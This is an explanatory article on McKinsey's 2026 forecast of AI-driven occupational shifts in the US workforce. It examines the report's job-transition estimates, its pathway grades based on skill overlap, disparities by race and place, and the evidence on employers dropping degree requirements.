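# Employer and policy responses proposed in McKinsey's 2026 report on the US workforce

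## What does the report forecast, and what does it ask for?

*Workforce in motion*, by Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, is an 82-page report on the future of the American job market, published by the McKinsey Global Institute (MGI) on September 29, 2026. It forecasts how artificial intelligence and other kinds of automation may change the demand for workers by 2035, and proposes ways to help people move out of shrinking occupations and into growing ones. MGI is the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company (Miller, 2023, *Women will be more likely to be forced to switch occupations*). McKinsey makes its money by advising large organizations, and the report's proposals begin with changes for employers to make.

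The report's five authors are María Jesús Ramírez, Kweilin Ellingrud, Tanguy Catlin, Diego Castresana and Anna Kortis. Catlin also directs MGI. Less than two weeks after the report was published, Catlin and Eric Kutcher, who chairs McKinsey in North America, presented its argument and proposals to a wider audience in a commentary for the business magazine Fortune, *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces* (Kutcher and Catlin, 2026).

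Under their central assumptions, Ramírez and colleagues estimate that automation could lower labor demand by the equivalent of roughly 36 million jobs over the decade. Growth in the AI industry and the wider economy could add more than 40 million (press accounts give about 41 million), for a net gain of around 5 million. Even so, roughly 11 million people, or about 7 percent of current employees, might have to change occupations because demand for their present one falls. Ramírez and colleagues call them transitioning workers and estimate that their number could range from 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how strongly adoption affects labor demand.

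More than 70 percent of the declining employment is in the bottom two fifths of the wage scale, mainly in office and administrative support, retail and sales, and transportation and logistics. Roughly 60 percent of the growing employment could be in the top two fifths, with much of the increase in healthcare, construction and management. Lower-wage workers are 7.6 times as likely as higher-wage workers to have to change occupation, according to Gioino's *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (2026).

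The authors conclude from this that "the next decade's challenge is mobility, not scarcity," a line Gioino quotes. They expect more jobs in 2035 than today and, because the population is aging, fewer people to fill them. If they are right, employers as a whole will be short of workers, while millions of people will be unable to move into the open jobs because these require different skills or credentials, are in other places, or pay differently. Only about one in seven transitioning workers has a direct pathway, the authors' term for a move that requires little retraining and no pay cut.

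The "not scarcity" half of the claim is more fragile. The surplus of 5 million jobs is a small difference between two large estimates, and it would vanish if job growth were about an eighth below the forecast. Part of that growth is jobs that McKinsey expects AI to create but cannot yet imagine. The rest of its case for growth is more concrete. It expects an older and richer population to want more care and other services that are hard to automate, and it expects the AI boom and the renewal of infrastructure to require builders and technicians.

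In a footnote, Ramírez and colleagues call all these numbers "model outputs under a base set of assumptions" and distinguish them from measurements of observed change. They estimated that 11 million people must move by assuming a pace of adoption and calculating what would follow.

### Automated hours and lost jobs

Estrada (2026) opens *McKinsey*, a column in Fortune's newsletter for finance chiefs, with the estimate that AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the next decade, and immediately adds that half the workforce will not disappear. Both can be true because automating an hour of work does not necessarily reduce the labor an employer needs by an hour.

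McKinsey distinguishes between displacement and augmentation, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026). Displacement is automation that reduces employers' need for labor, while augmentation is automation that supports workers, with higher productivity or new activities absorbing the time it frees. Automation is more likely to displace workers from standardized tasks whose results are easy to check and where mistakes do little harm. McKinsey contrasts answering a routine billing question with adjusting a patient's medication dose, as Gioino reports in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers* (2026). Ramírez and colleagues use the spreadsheet as their historical case. It did in seconds what had taken an accounting clerk a day. Clerical jobs built on manual calculation disappeared, but accountants did not, because judgment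 about the numbers became more valuable as calculation became easier.

The McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility, a sister body of MGI, estimated how much of the automated time would be displaced in a companion study published in November 2026. Automation would displace 36 percent of the hours it takes over from Asian workers, 37 percent from White workers, 40 percent from Black workers and 41 percent from Latino workers. EconoTimes also attributes to MGI's September report an estimate that automation could reduce current work hours by about 21 percent by 2035.

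The calculation below is one way to reconcile these figures. It is reconstructed from published, heavily rounded numbers, and McKinsey's own calculation may differ.

| For every 100 today | Number | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Work hours that automation takes over | about 55 | Inferred; Estrada gives "more than half" |
| Work hours that employers no longer need | about 21 | MGI's estimate, as EconoTimes reports it |
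| Workers who must change occupation | about 7 | Ramírez and colleagues |

The 55 percent figure is 21 percent divided by 0.38, where 0.38 is a guess at the average displaced share across all workers. It agrees with "more than half", which gives it some support. The 21 percent can also be checked against the number of jobs. If 11 million people are 7 percent of employees, there are about 157 million employees, and 21 percent of those is 33 million, not far from the published loss of 36 million.

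The 21 percent most likely already excludes augmented hours. Gioino gives this figure and the displaced shares in consecutive sentences, so a reader could easily take the shares as fractions of the 21 percent. But around 40 percent of 21 percent is only 8 percent of hours, or some 13 million jobs, which does not match a loss of 36 million.

The "more than half" figure is also easy to confuse with an older one. In November 2025, MGI estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 57 percent of US work hours, and called this "not a forecast of job losses", as Robotics and Automation News (2025) reported. That estimate measured technical potential, whereas the 2035 figures depend on what technology employers actually use and how soon.

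The gap between hours automated and jobs lost can be just as wide within a single occupational group. Automation could take on about 80 percent of the hours in office and administrative support, the group with the largest expected losses, but Estrada cautions that this does not mean 80 percent of those jobs will disappear. Many people would keep their job title but do different work. Ramírez and colleagues expect that more than 70 percent of all workers may spend over 15 percent of their time on new tasks.

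Ramírez and colleagues explain only in outline why 36 million lost jobs would force just 11 million people to change occupation. They say that much of the shift happens within occupations. To see how that could work, imagine an economy with just two occupations. In the first, automation removes 20 million jobs and growth adds 9 million, so 11 million people have to leave. In the second, automation removes 16 million jobs and growth adds 32 million, so nobody has to leave and there are 16 million more jobs than before. In total, automation removes 36 million jobs, growth adds 41 million, and 11 million workers have to change occupation. The other 25 million lost jobs push nobody out of an occupation, because growth in the same occupation makes up for them.

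The example leaves out retirement, which matters in an aging workforce. An occupation can shrink for years just because employers do not replace people who retire. The example also treats everyone in an occupation as interchangeable. A clerk whose employer closes the department may lose a job and a year's pay even if demand for clerks holds up elsewhere, and the 11 million would not include that clerk.

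### Counting the moves

Kutcher and Catlin write that over the coming decade, an average of 770,000 workers a year will have to "cross occupational lines", 3.6 times the historical rate. That comes to 7.7 million people over ten years, well short of 11 million. The difference is probably the people who, they write in the same sentence, "find work within the occupational group they already know." MGI sorts occupations into 22 groups, using US Bureau of Labor Statistics categories. A cashier who becomes a sales representative changes occupation but stays in the sales group, while one who becomes a home health aide leaves it.

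The 770,000 appears to count only moves between groups, and the total for all forced moves would be closer to 1.1 million a year. Gioino, writing in October, also describes the 770,000 as people who move to an entirely different field, such as from retail to healthcare.

McKinsey's earlier data also suggest that MGI's count is narrow. Gioino reports 788,000 moves a year of the kind in question for the pandemic years 2019 to 2022. But in 2023, according to Quartz, McKinsey counted 8.6 million changes of occupation over the same period, which is more than 2 million a year even when spread over four full years. The historical rate is even harder to read as a count of everyone who changed occupation. Dividing 770,000 by 3.6 gives about 214,000 a year, while the 2023 figures show nearly 2 million people a year changing occupation before the pandemic. This is a guess, but MGI may be counting net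 flows, for example by offsetting moves from retail into healthcare against moves the other way, which would explain the low number.

Some of the coverage lost the distinction. Estrada writes that 770,000 workers a year may need to "change occupations", without mentioning groups. IT之家's *麦肯锡：到2035年，约1100万美国劳动者或因AI替代岗位而需转行* (2026), a Chinese technology site's summary of the forecast, makes a larger error, giving 215,000 as the number of Americans who change occupation in a normal year. The actual number is in the millions, and most of those changes happen without any help from the policies discussed here. The forecast is about an additional flow of people who have to leave their occupations because demand for their work has fallen, and many of them would have to move into very different work.

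According to the report, as Gioino relays it, the labor market handled about this many moves a year during the pandemic without lasting damage. But Kutcher and Catlin point out that the pandemic surge lasted a year or two, and they expect this one to last at least a decade. Many workers in the earlier surge were also leaving for something better when employers were desperate to hire, unlike a mail sorter whose work is disappearing.

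### The proposals, by who would have to act

Kutcher and Catlin's proposals follow from their diagnosis and concentrate on how workers move from one job to the next. Their list omits public works, shorter hours and a guaranteed income, which someone who feared a shortage of jobs would ask for. The best-known request is skills-based hiring, which means choosing applicants by demonstrated ability instead of degrees or past job titles. Neely (2026) singles it out as McKinsey's recommendation to employers in *The jobs number is the easy part (State of AI)*, an adviser's note on the forecast. The McKinsey Global Institute had already made much the same request in 2023.

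Except where another source appears, the items below come from the commentary by Kutcher and Catlin.

- **Employers** should hire on demonstrated skills, drop degree requirements that no law imposes, test applicants with practical assessments, and build apprenticeships for the workers they already have. MGI also wants companies to track whether employees move into new roles, whether more vacancies go to insiders and how workers fare, alongside the savings from AI, as Estrada reports.
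- **States** should prune their occupational licensing rules and make credentials modular and stackable, so that short qualifications count toward longer ones.
- **Colleges and worker-training agencies** should start from the requirements of growing occupations and build their courses to match, and should make their graduates' earnings public.
- **Governments** should offer subsidized education, tax incentives for people who retrain, and tax breaks for companies. Kutcher and Catlin do not assign these to a level of government, but changes to the federal income tax would need Congress.

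## What makes a move from a shrinking job to a growing one easy or hard?

Some forced moves need a few weeks of training and others need a college degree. To tell them apart, Ramírez and colleagues grade each pathway, meaning each possible move from one occupation to another, on four conditions:

1. Employers need more people in the new occupation.
2. The worker already has many of the skills it requires.
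3. It pays at least as much as the old one.
4. Any credential that the law demands takes little time to earn.

Ramírez and colleagues measure the second condition by skill overlap, which is the share of the new occupation's required skills that the worker already has. They classify skills using two existing catalogues, one from the labor-market data company Lightcast and the other, ESCO, from the European Union.

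The share of a new job's required skills that a worker already has depends on the direction of the move. Suppose a cook's job requires 20 skills and a restaurant manager's requires 40, with 15 in common. The cook has 15 of the manager's 40 skills, or 38 percent, while the manager has 15 of the cook's 20, or 75 percent. The overlap therefore tends to be lower when the new job requires more skills than the old one. This matters for the whole forecast because Ramírez and colleagues expect growing jobs to require more skills than shrinking ones.

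Moves fall into three grades of difficulty, based on the four conditions together. The numbers of workers in the table are the published shares multiplied by the central estimate of 11 million.

| Grade | What the move involves | Training time | Share of transitioning workers | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Limited retraining and no loss of income | Under six months | About 14% | 1.5 million |
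| Winding | More new skills, or a pay cut | Up to two years | About 41% | 4.5 million |
| Unpaved | Large skill gaps, lower pay or additional required credentials | Not stated | About 45% | 5 million |

The training limits of six months and two years come from Neely, who took them from a summary published under the name State of AI. They are third-hand, since Ramírez and colleagues define the grades in words such as "limited retraining". The shares of workers are better supported, because Ramírez and colleagues report that one in seven workers has a direct pathway and almost half have an unpaved one. This matches Neely's 14 and 45 percent and leaves about 41 percent in between.

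If the same shares held across McKinsey's range of 6 million to 16 million moves, 0.8 million to 2.2 million people would have a direct pathway and 2.7 million to 7.2 million would have an unpaved one. The shares might well change, though, because faster automation would affect other occupations, whose workers could move into different jobs.

The definitions leave some room for judgment. A pay cut can make a pathway either winding or unpaved, and the definitions don't give a figure for where a modest skill gap becomes a large one. The shares add up to 100 percent, so each worker is presumably graded by the best pathway available.

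Ramírez and colleagues also write that every transitioning worker has some pathway into growing work, but that barriers can make any pathway impassable in practice. In an earlier model, the World Economic Forum (2018) similarly estimated that by 2026, over 95 percent of displaced US workers could move into growing jobs with retraining. Without it, 16 percent would have no job to move to and another quarter would have at most three options. Almost anyone can reach a growing job in a model that allows enough training, so the share of workers with a direct pathway is more informative than the share with any pathway.

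Even 14 percent may be too high. The fourth condition covers only credentials required by law. MGI appears to treat employers' preferences for other credentials separately, as barriers that can lower a pathway's grade or block it. If the 14 percent doesn't account for these preferences, fewer than 1.5 million people have an easy move in practice.

### Three moves and their obstacles

Kutcher and Catlin illustrate the model with three moves, and the obstacle is different in each.

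The skills of administrative assistants and project managers overlap by about 58 percent. Assistants already plan, schedule, coordinate operations, document decisions and deal with stakeholders. To become project managers, they would have to learn project-scheduling methods, process improvement, forecasting, quality management and business development. Kutcher and Catlin consider that gap manageable, and the move brings a substantial raise.

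Many project-manager postings stop the assistant by asking for a bachelor's degree and a professional certification, which can cost thousands of dollars and take several years to earn. Neither is legally required to manage projects. This looks like a good pathway on the four conditions alone, but an assistant could still apply for years without getting an interview.

This example has another problem, which Kutcher and Catlin do not discuss. Automation is making most of the skills the assistant would bring less valuable. Scheduling and documentation are a large part of office and administrative support, where automation could take on most of the hours. Software that schedules meetings and writes up decisions for a department can do the same for a project. Part of the 58 percent overlap is therefore in work that neither occupation will need people for. Skill in dealing with stakeholders may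 hold its value better.

A dishwasher who wants to become a home health aide has only about 20 percent of the required skills. The missing skills include assisting patients and assessing vital signs. Certification takes a month of instruction, although many employers prefer a nursing assistant credential that takes longer.

A move between jobs with very little overlap can still take only a month of mandatory training. Overlap measures how much of a job is new to the worker, but some new things take a month to learn and others take years. Low pay may be a bigger obstacle for a dishwasher moving into healthcare support. Kutcher and Catlin note that 92 percent of healthcare support jobs are in the bottom two fifths of the wage scale, so a dishwasher who trains, qualifies and finds steady work could still be poor.

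The skills used in packaging and production fabrication overlap by about 52 percent, including lifting, quality control and driving forklifts. A packager who moves into fabrication gets a meaningful raise and needs no credential, but would still have to learn mechanical assembly, drilling, fine motor skills, advanced quality control and how to use particular machines. Much of this is hard to practice away from a factory floor, so the packager probably needs an employer willing to hire first and teach afterwards.

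The three percentages may not be comparable. Kutcher and Catlin describe the 58 percent as a share of what a project manager does, the 20 percent as a share of the skills an aide needs, and the 52 percent as a share of the skills the packager already has. The last would be a different measure from MGI's. A packager with a short list of skills could use half of them in fabrication and still lack most of what the new job takes. The difference may just be loose wording in a magazine article, but it is a reason not to rank the moves by these numbers.

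### Who has the worst options?

Low-paid workers are the most likely to have to move and have the fewest easy moves. Gioino reports that only about 10 percent of transitioning workers who earn less than $38,000 a year have a direct pathway, compared with almost 40 percent in the top wage bracket. The average is 14 percent, close to the lower figure, because most workers who have to move are low-paid.

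The risk of having to change occupation is 7.6 times as high for people on lower wages as for people on higher ones. Among workers who have to move, about 90 percent of the low-paid lack a direct pathway, compared with about 60 percent of the highest-paid. A low-paid worker is therefore roughly 11 times as likely as a high-paid one to need a new occupation and lack a direct pathway into one. This is only a rough calculation, since McKinsey may draw the line between lower and higher wages differently for the two figures.

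Pay is unlikely to hold back low-paid workers, since they can move to almost any growing occupation without a pay cut. The remaining obstacles are skills and credentials. Growing jobs are mostly in the top two fifths of the wage scale and have more requirements, so they overlap less with jobs that have few. The growing jobs that are easier to enter, such as home health aide, often pay little more than the job the worker is leaving.

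*Advancing US economic mobility in the age of AI*, the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility's November 2026 follow-up, examines how these burdens differ by race and place. According to EconoTimes, the institute mapped work activities across about 900 occupations and compared projected labor demand in 2025 and 2035, using MGI's research and federal data on jobs and households. It estimates that Black and Latino workers are about 20 percent more likely than White workers to need an entirely new occupation by 2035.

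Much of the difference comes from the jobs people hold now. Black workers are overrepresented in all six occupations where McKinsey expects demand to fall fastest. They hold 37 percent of mail sorting and processing jobs, about three times their workforce share. Demand for that work could fall by more than half. Latino workers hold 43 percent of jobs as hand packers and packagers, 2.3 times their workforce share.

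Automation could take over about the same share of hours in every racial group. Displacement is only 8 to 11 percent more common among Black and Latino workers than among White workers, which accounts for about half of the 20 percent gap in the need to change jobs. The rest presumably comes from which jobs grow. Gioino reports that if each group kept its present mix of jobs, total hours would grow by 1.4 percent for Latino workers, 2.1 percent for Black workers, 3.4 percent for White workers and 5.8 percent for Asian workers. Black and Latino workers therefore have less growth in the kinds of jobs they already hold to absorb the losses.

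Physical work makes up 35 percent of Black workers' hours and 39 percent of Latino workers' hours, compared with 26 percent for White workers. It is unclear how much this difference explains, because Duwain Pinder, a McKinsey partner, told Fortune that displacement does not vary much between physical and mental work. In both, standardized tasks are more exposed. Robots also need capital and infrastructure, so they may spread more slowly than software and give some manual workers more time.

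These estimates probably understate the racial gap in practice. They are based on people's occupations and the pathways between them, so a Black packager and a White packager get the same grade. They leave out any discrimination workers face when they apply for jobs. McKinsey's *Unlocking experience-based job progressions for millions of workers*, a 2021 study with the Markle Foundation, the National Urban League and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, lists racial discrimination among the barriers for unemployed workers of color.

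The follow-up shows a similar pattern for rural workers, but in less detail. Physical tasks make up 34 percent of their hours, compared with 28 percent for urban workers, and they hold 28 percent of mail carrier jobs and the same share of dishwasher jobs. EconoTimes' account of the study covers its diagnosis but mentions no remedies.

Distance also makes it harder to move from a shrinking job to a growing one. About 76 percent of growing jobs cannot be done remotely, according to Gioino, including work in hospitals, on construction sites and in data centers. Distance is not among the model's four conditions, so a pathway could count as direct even if the nearest opening is a day's drive away.

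How much distance matters depends on the job. Home health aides work wherever old people live, and most regions have a hospital and some building work, so an on-site job may be close by. But a worker may have to relocate for a job at a data center. Richard Florida, an urbanist whom Gioino interviewed, argues that people do relocate for opportunity and points to newcomers in Miami and Nashville. But after the Great Recession, job growth was heavily concentrated in urban areas, and the McKinsey Global Institute noted in an earlier study that geographic mobility had declined, even though more people might have been expected to leave distressed places for those jobs.

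### Do people move where their skills overlap?

How useful MGI's grades are depends on whether people can and do move between occupations with similar skills. Researchers could test this directly by ranking every pair of occupations by skill overlap and checking whether workers switch more often between the pairs with the most overlap. The studies below don't run that test on MGI's scores, but they examine moves people actually made.

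Brookings' *Moving Up* (2021) treats the labor market as a network, with occupations as points and workers' moves as links. An algorithm found 15 clusters of occupations, with many moves within each cluster and few out of it. The clusters differ sharply in wages, who works in them and the chances of advancing.

Workers rarely leave their cluster of occupations, which supports MGI's view that moves into unfamiliar work will be difficult. This may be because people move where their skills carry over, but occupations in the same cluster may also share employers, credentials or neighborhoods. Pathways that look good on a list of skills may therefore still be hard to follow if they cross clusters.

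McKinsey's 2021 study took roughly the opposite approach to the 2026 model, starting with the job histories of 29 million people, over four million of them without a four-year degree. McKinsey used these histories to identify which moves from low-wage jobs ("origins") to better-paid, more secure ones ("targets") had enough precedent to be realistic for others. It found 77 "gateway" occupations that had worked as stepping stones between the two.

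Someone comparing job descriptions could easily miss some of the moves. About 11,000 customer-service representatives in the data moved into entry-level IT jobs, such as computer user support. Around 7,000 food-service workers moved into business roles, such as selling advertising or financial services. In 53 of the 77 gateways, the skills people most often brought from their old job were interpersonal, such as communication and customer service.

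That partly supports the overlap measure, since skills did carry over. But a count of shared skills can easily underweight the ones that mattered. Being good with customers might be one skill that waiters and sales agents share, alongside dozens that they don't. Unless MGI gives more weight to the important skills, its model could classify that move as unpaved.

Seven thousand moves among 29 million histories show that a move is possible, but not that a typical waiter who tried it would succeed, because the count leaves out people who tried and failed.

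A single grade may also mislead when a worker could reach a job through a stepping stone, because MGI defines a pathway as one move between two occupations. In one of the study's examples, a waiter becomes a training specialist and later a sales manager. Going straight from waiter to sales manager might look hopeless, although each of the two steps is feasible for some people. But someone who has just lost a job may not be able to wait for a benefit that comes two jobs later.

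An occupation's average pay can overstate what a worker without a four-year degree would earn there. In the job postings that McKinsey examined in 2021, sales and related jobs offered a median of $45,696 overall, but $31,104 in postings that accepted applicants without a four-year degree. If MGI compares average pay across occupations, a worker without a degree may get a much smaller raise than the comparison suggests, and a move that appears to involve no pay cut could involve one.

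Many more workers switched occupations during the pandemic, even though the skills most occupations require cannot have changed much between 2019 and 2022. The McKinsey Global Institute attributed the increase to workers' willingness to change careers and to a tight labor market, which encouraged companies to consider a wider range of applicants. About 48 million Americans left their jobs in 2021 and 51 million in 2022, although the institute cautioned that the data do not fully show what they did next.

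MGI's demand condition only partly captures how urgently employers need workers, because an occupation can grow over the long run without employers being desperate to fill jobs this month. MGI's conditions also leave out workers' willingness to move. McKinsey's *The upskilling imperative* argues that American workers have historically embraced changes of occupation, but many may still turn down a particular one, like the dishwasher who sees little to gain from becoming an aide.

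Workers also have to know that a pathway exists. Fuller, McKittrick and colleagues (2026) spent two years studying how low-wage workers and community college students find and use career information. In *Pivots Without Pathways*, they describe careers as increasingly made up of pivots, with people finding their own way through a fragmented and volatile labor market. A model that compares all occupations at once can find good moves that no packager knows about. That is a reason to publish the pathways, but also to expect fewer people to take them than the grades imply.

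On this evidence, skill overlap is better suited to suggesting moves worth investigating than to predicting how many people will make them. Assistants still need a degree for some jobs that use many of the same skills, and thousands of waiters moved into sales despite a low overlap.

Relying on past moves instead would also be a problem, because AI may close some of the routes that people used to take. McKinsey's *The impact of generative AI on Black communities* reports that 74 percent of Black workers have no college degree and that one in eight of them had moved into a gateway or target job in the previous five years. It estimates that generative AI may be able to perform about half of such jobs sometime between 2030 and 2060. Customer support, office support and production supervision are among the tasks most at risk. In an analysis described in Workshift's *AI won't just disrupt jobs,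 it'll disrupt mobility*, the research groups Brookings Metro and Opportunity@Work warn that AI could limit income growth for millions of workers by breaking up the sequences of jobs through which they used to advance. A customer-service representative whose job disappears might then find that the entry-level IT jobs that thousands of earlier representatives moved into have gone too.

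## Would removing credential requirements open the growing jobs?

Kutcher and Catlin call credential requirements the most common hurdle, such as the degree requirement that keeps an administrative assistant from becoming a project manager. They report that 85 percent of growing jobs require a credential. The law sets the requirement for about 38 percent, mostly where safety and public trust are at stake. For another 47 percent, employers prefer a credential, which may be a degree, a certificate or a previous job title. They conclude that nearly half of the credential problem is a hiring convention, which they consider easier to change.

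The 38 percent of jobs where the law requires a credential and the 47 percent where employers prefer one add up to the 85 percent that have a credential requirement, so both figures must be shares of all growing employment. Estrada gives the 38 percent as a share of "those jobs", meaning the ones with a credential. If both figures were shares of those jobs, 15 percent of them would have a requirement that came from neither the law nor the employer. Employer preferences account for 47 of every 85 credentialed jobs, or about 55 percent, so "nearly half" understates their share.

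It is less clear how many jobs employers could open by dropping degree requirements. Kutcher and Catlin don't break the 47 percent down into degrees, certificates and job titles, and Ramírez and colleagues' definition of a credential doesn't include job titles. Under that definition, a credential can also be both legally required and preferred by employers, so the two groups of jobs may not be as separate as the percentages make them look. For example, if home health aides count toward the 38 percent because of their mandatory month of training, employers could still make the job easier to enter by no longer asking for the nursing assistant credential, which takes longer to earn.

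More than a third of workers also hold a nondegree credential already, according to *The Role of Nondegree Credentials in Education and Training* (Strohl, 2026). That credential only helps if it is the one the new job requires.

### Effect on the pathway grades

If every employer dropped its preferences for credentials, no pathway's grade in McKinsey's model would change, because the model's four conditions include credentials only where the law requires them. The estimate that about 1.5 million people have a direct pathway would also stay the same. But more of those people might get hired, and so might some of the people on winding pathways.

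But if Ramírez and colleagues adjust the grades for employers' preferences in a later step, dropping those preferences would raise the grades of some pathways. The assistant who wants to manage projects would benefit either way.

Dropping a credential preference doesn't give workers the skills they need, though. A packager who wants to work in fabrication faces no credential requirement but still has to learn mechanical assembly. If people normally learn to run a computer network by studying for a certificate, an employer who stops asking for the certificate still needs someone who can run the network.

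Removing credential requirements doesn't create vacancies. When an assistant gets a job that would have gone to a graduate, the graduate has to look elsewhere. The gain is clearest when the job would otherwise have stayed empty, and Kutcher and Catlin expect that to happen more often as the population ages.

### Why employers ask for degrees

An employer that drops a degree requirement and moves to skills-based hiring also has to work out what the job involves, describe those tasks in the posting, and make sure the software that sorts applications doesn't discard people without degrees. It then needs a way to test whether applicants can do the work. For example, it might give a candidate for project coordinator an hour to fix a schedule that has slipped by two weeks. Interviewers ask everyone the same questions and score the answers by the same criteria. If the company's pay scale assumes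 a degree, the company has to change that too.

Screening applicants by degree is much easier than assessing their ability. *Tearing the Paper Ceiling* (Heck, Corcoran de Castillo and colleagues, 2024) explains this with the economics of signaling. An employer can't directly observe how capable an applicant is, and finding out is expensive. A degree is visible at a glance and has some connection with ability, so a busy employer uses it instead. Economists call this rational inattention, because ignoring information can make sense when it costs too much to collect. As more people get degrees, a degree does less to distinguish applicants, but it remains just as easy to check.

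Credential requirements mostly burden people other than the employer. The assistant would have to spend years on a qualification that an employer can check for in seconds. The employer also loses good applicants it never sees, but that loss doesn't appear in anyone's budget. This is a reason to doubt that conventions are easy to change. It also casts doubt on Kutcher and Catlin's claim that practical assessments and their other measures cost less than hiring a credentialed outsider, at least for the manager who has to run the assessments. They give no figures for this claim.

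Employers' habit of requiring a degree is weak evidence that the job needs one. Heck and colleagues calculate that 49 percent of workers with a bachelor's degree are in occupations where at least 30 percent of workers don't have one. They also cite a 2023 study by the organization Generation, in which employers who saw blind résumés were as likely to invite applicants with certifications to interviews as those with traditional degrees. Actual hiring decisions have been harder to change.

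### What happened when companies dropped the degree

The best evidence on actual hires comes from *Skills-Based Hiring* (Sigelman, Fuller and Martin, 2024), a study by Harvard Business School and the Burning Glass Institute, which researches the labor market. The study used 316 million online job postings to track large firms' requirements for the same occupation over time. Counting each occupation at a particular firm as one role, firms dropped a degree requirement for some 27,000 of about 770,000 roles between 2014 and 2023.

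The researchers could match postings for 11,332 of those roles to the career histories of people the firm hired, with at least a year of hiring before and after the change. They compared the results with similar roles at similar firms. On average, the share of hires without a bachelor's degree rose by about 3.5 percentage points.

The effect is small partly because employers never strictly enforced the old requirement. Between 52 and 57 percent of people hired into these roles had a bachelor's degree, both before and after the change. More than 40 percent therefore had none, even when the advertisements asked for one.

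The average also conceals large differences between firms.

| Group | Share of firms | Hiring of people without degrees | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | 37% | Rose by about 18 percent and stayed higher | Walmart, Apple, General Motors, State of Minnesota |
| In name only | 45% | Little or no change | Bank of America, Amazon, Oracle |
| Backsliders | 18% | Rose at first, then fell back | Nike, Uber, Delta Air Lines, Commonwealth of Massachusetts |

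The 18 percent is probably 18 percentage points, because Sigelman and colleagues also write that the average change of 3.5 points was less than a quarter of what the top third of firms achieved. The firms that changed only in name had started with somewhat more workers without degrees, so some may have had little left to change.

The study estimates that skills-based hiring led to about 97,000 additional hires of people without degrees in 2023, fewer than one in 700 of the year's 77 million hires. The estimate does not include people without degrees who would have been hired anyway. It is so low partly because only about 3.6 percent of all roles had dropped the degree requirement.

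A rough calculation separates the two causes. When Sigelman and colleagues first observed the roles at large firms, 42 percent required a bachelor's degree. If all of those roles had dropped the requirement, and the share of hires without a degree had risen by the average 3.5 points in each, about 1.5 of every 100 hires would have gone to someone without a degree instead of a graduate. Across 77 million hires, that would be more than a million a year, about as many as the forced changes of occupation that McKinsey expects. The real number would probably be lower, since the firms that dropped the requirement first were presumably the ones that found it easiest. Displaced workers would also have to compete with other applicants for those jobs.

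Employers who follow through do seem to benefit. Of the workers without degrees hired into these roles, 58 percent were still there after two years, compared with 48 percent of their colleagues with degrees. Sigelman and colleagues rightly present this as a gain for employers, but part of the reason may be that workers without degrees have fewer other jobs open to them. If every competitor also dropped its degree requirement, the advantage could shrink.

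The workers' pay rose by about 25 percent, or more than $12,400 a year. The researchers estimated this from salary surveys and advertised salaries because they didn't have payroll records. The estimate also describes people who got a better job, many of whom were presumably employed when they applied. A clerk whose department has closed has less time to hold out for a raise.

The researchers estimate that employers could readily open at least another 250,000 jobs a year. Construction managers account for more than 60,000 of these, and McKinsey expects both construction and management to grow. But the list also includes payroll and production planning clerks. These are office support jobs, where McKinsey expects the largest losses, so opening them would help people into work that may not last.

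### Why the follow-through is weak

Sigelman and colleagues point out that hiring managers compare applicants with each other, not with a description of the job. The vacancy is costing money, and the manager has to narrow the applicants to a shortlist somehow. If two people look equally suitable and only one has a degree, choosing the graduate feels safer, and removing the degree requirement does not change that.

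Amanda Winters, who advises state governments on skills-based hiring at the National Governors Association, goes further. She says in The Hechinger Report's *No college degree, no problem?* that managers have no reason not to prefer graduates who also have the skills. That seems right, so skills-based hiring helps an assistant without a degree who is better at the job than a competing graduate, but does much less for one who is only as good.

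*Credential Fluency* (Rao, Weathers and Martin, 2026), a follow-up two years later, found much the same gap. It looked at more than 1,000 major employers for the Burning Glass Institute and OneTen, a coalition that promotes careers for people without four-year degrees. After firms dropped a degree requirement, the share of their hires who held some other credential rose by 2 percentage points. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 3.5 points in the earlier study, because a graduate can also hold a certificate. Most firms removed the degree requirement without replacing it, so managers had no new information to guide their hiring.

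Rao and colleagues also found no correlation between how often firms ask for non-degree credentials and how often they hire people who have them. Technology companies rarely mention such credentials in postings but are the most likely to hire people who hold them. Job advertisements could easily mislead a worker who uses them to decide what to study.

The researchers blame ordinary obstacles. Much applicant-tracking software has fields for a degree but none for a certificate's issuer or expiry date, and managers don't recognize the certificates. Few companies check how the people they hired this way performed, so internal skeptics never see evidence that might change their minds.

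In a survey by OneTen and the polling firm Ipsos, 86 percent of managers viewed skills-first hiring positively, but only about a third applied it consistently, according to TechIntelPro's *OneTen Report* (2025).

The state of the labor market also matters. The number of roles dropping degree requirements each year rose almost fourfold between 2014 and 2023, with a peak in 2022, when workers were scarce. By late 2025 they no longer were, and The Hechinger Report warned that federal layoffs were sending more graduates into the job hunt and might tempt employers to restore the requirements. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *No degree, no job?* (2025) describes Cheryl Wilson, a 64-year-old with decades of corporate experience, who was still looking for work two years after a software company laid her off. Her age may be part of the difficulty, but she resembles the people McKinsey is worried about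 more closely than those who changed jobs in 2022 do.

A randomized experiment could separate the effect of a job advertisement's wording from other differences between firms. One, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their trials in advance, was marked completed in June 2026. The plan was to show about 10,000 job seekers one of three versions of a posting: one that required a degree, one that omitted the requirement, and one that openly welcomed people who learned their skills elsewhere. About 500 recruiters would then rate applicants, with the wording of the posting varied at random. The design covers who applies and whom recruiters recommend, but not final hiring decisions, where the earlier studies found the gap.

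### State governments as employers

State governments have gone further than most companies, at least on paper. Maryland began in March 2022, and by late 2024 half of the states had committed to removing unnecessary degree requirements from their own jobs. They had a practical motive, because managers with few applicants can't be as selective. Heck and colleagues report that applications per public-sector job fell by 74 percent between 2016 and 2022, and that half of the jobs drew ten applicants or fewer.

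Heck and colleagues compared job postings across states and years, controlling for state, occupation and general trends. Each additional year under such a policy lowered the share of state postings that required a bachelor's degree by about 2.5 percentage points. Three of the four authors work for Opportunity@Work, a nonprofit that campaigns for these policies, so they have a stake in the result. Some states have moved much faster. In Virginia, the share of postings without a degree requirement rose from 58 percent in 2019 to 90 percent in 2024, according to the Institute for Responsive Government's *Government That Delivers*. The governor didn't announce the change until 2023, so part of the increase may have come before it.

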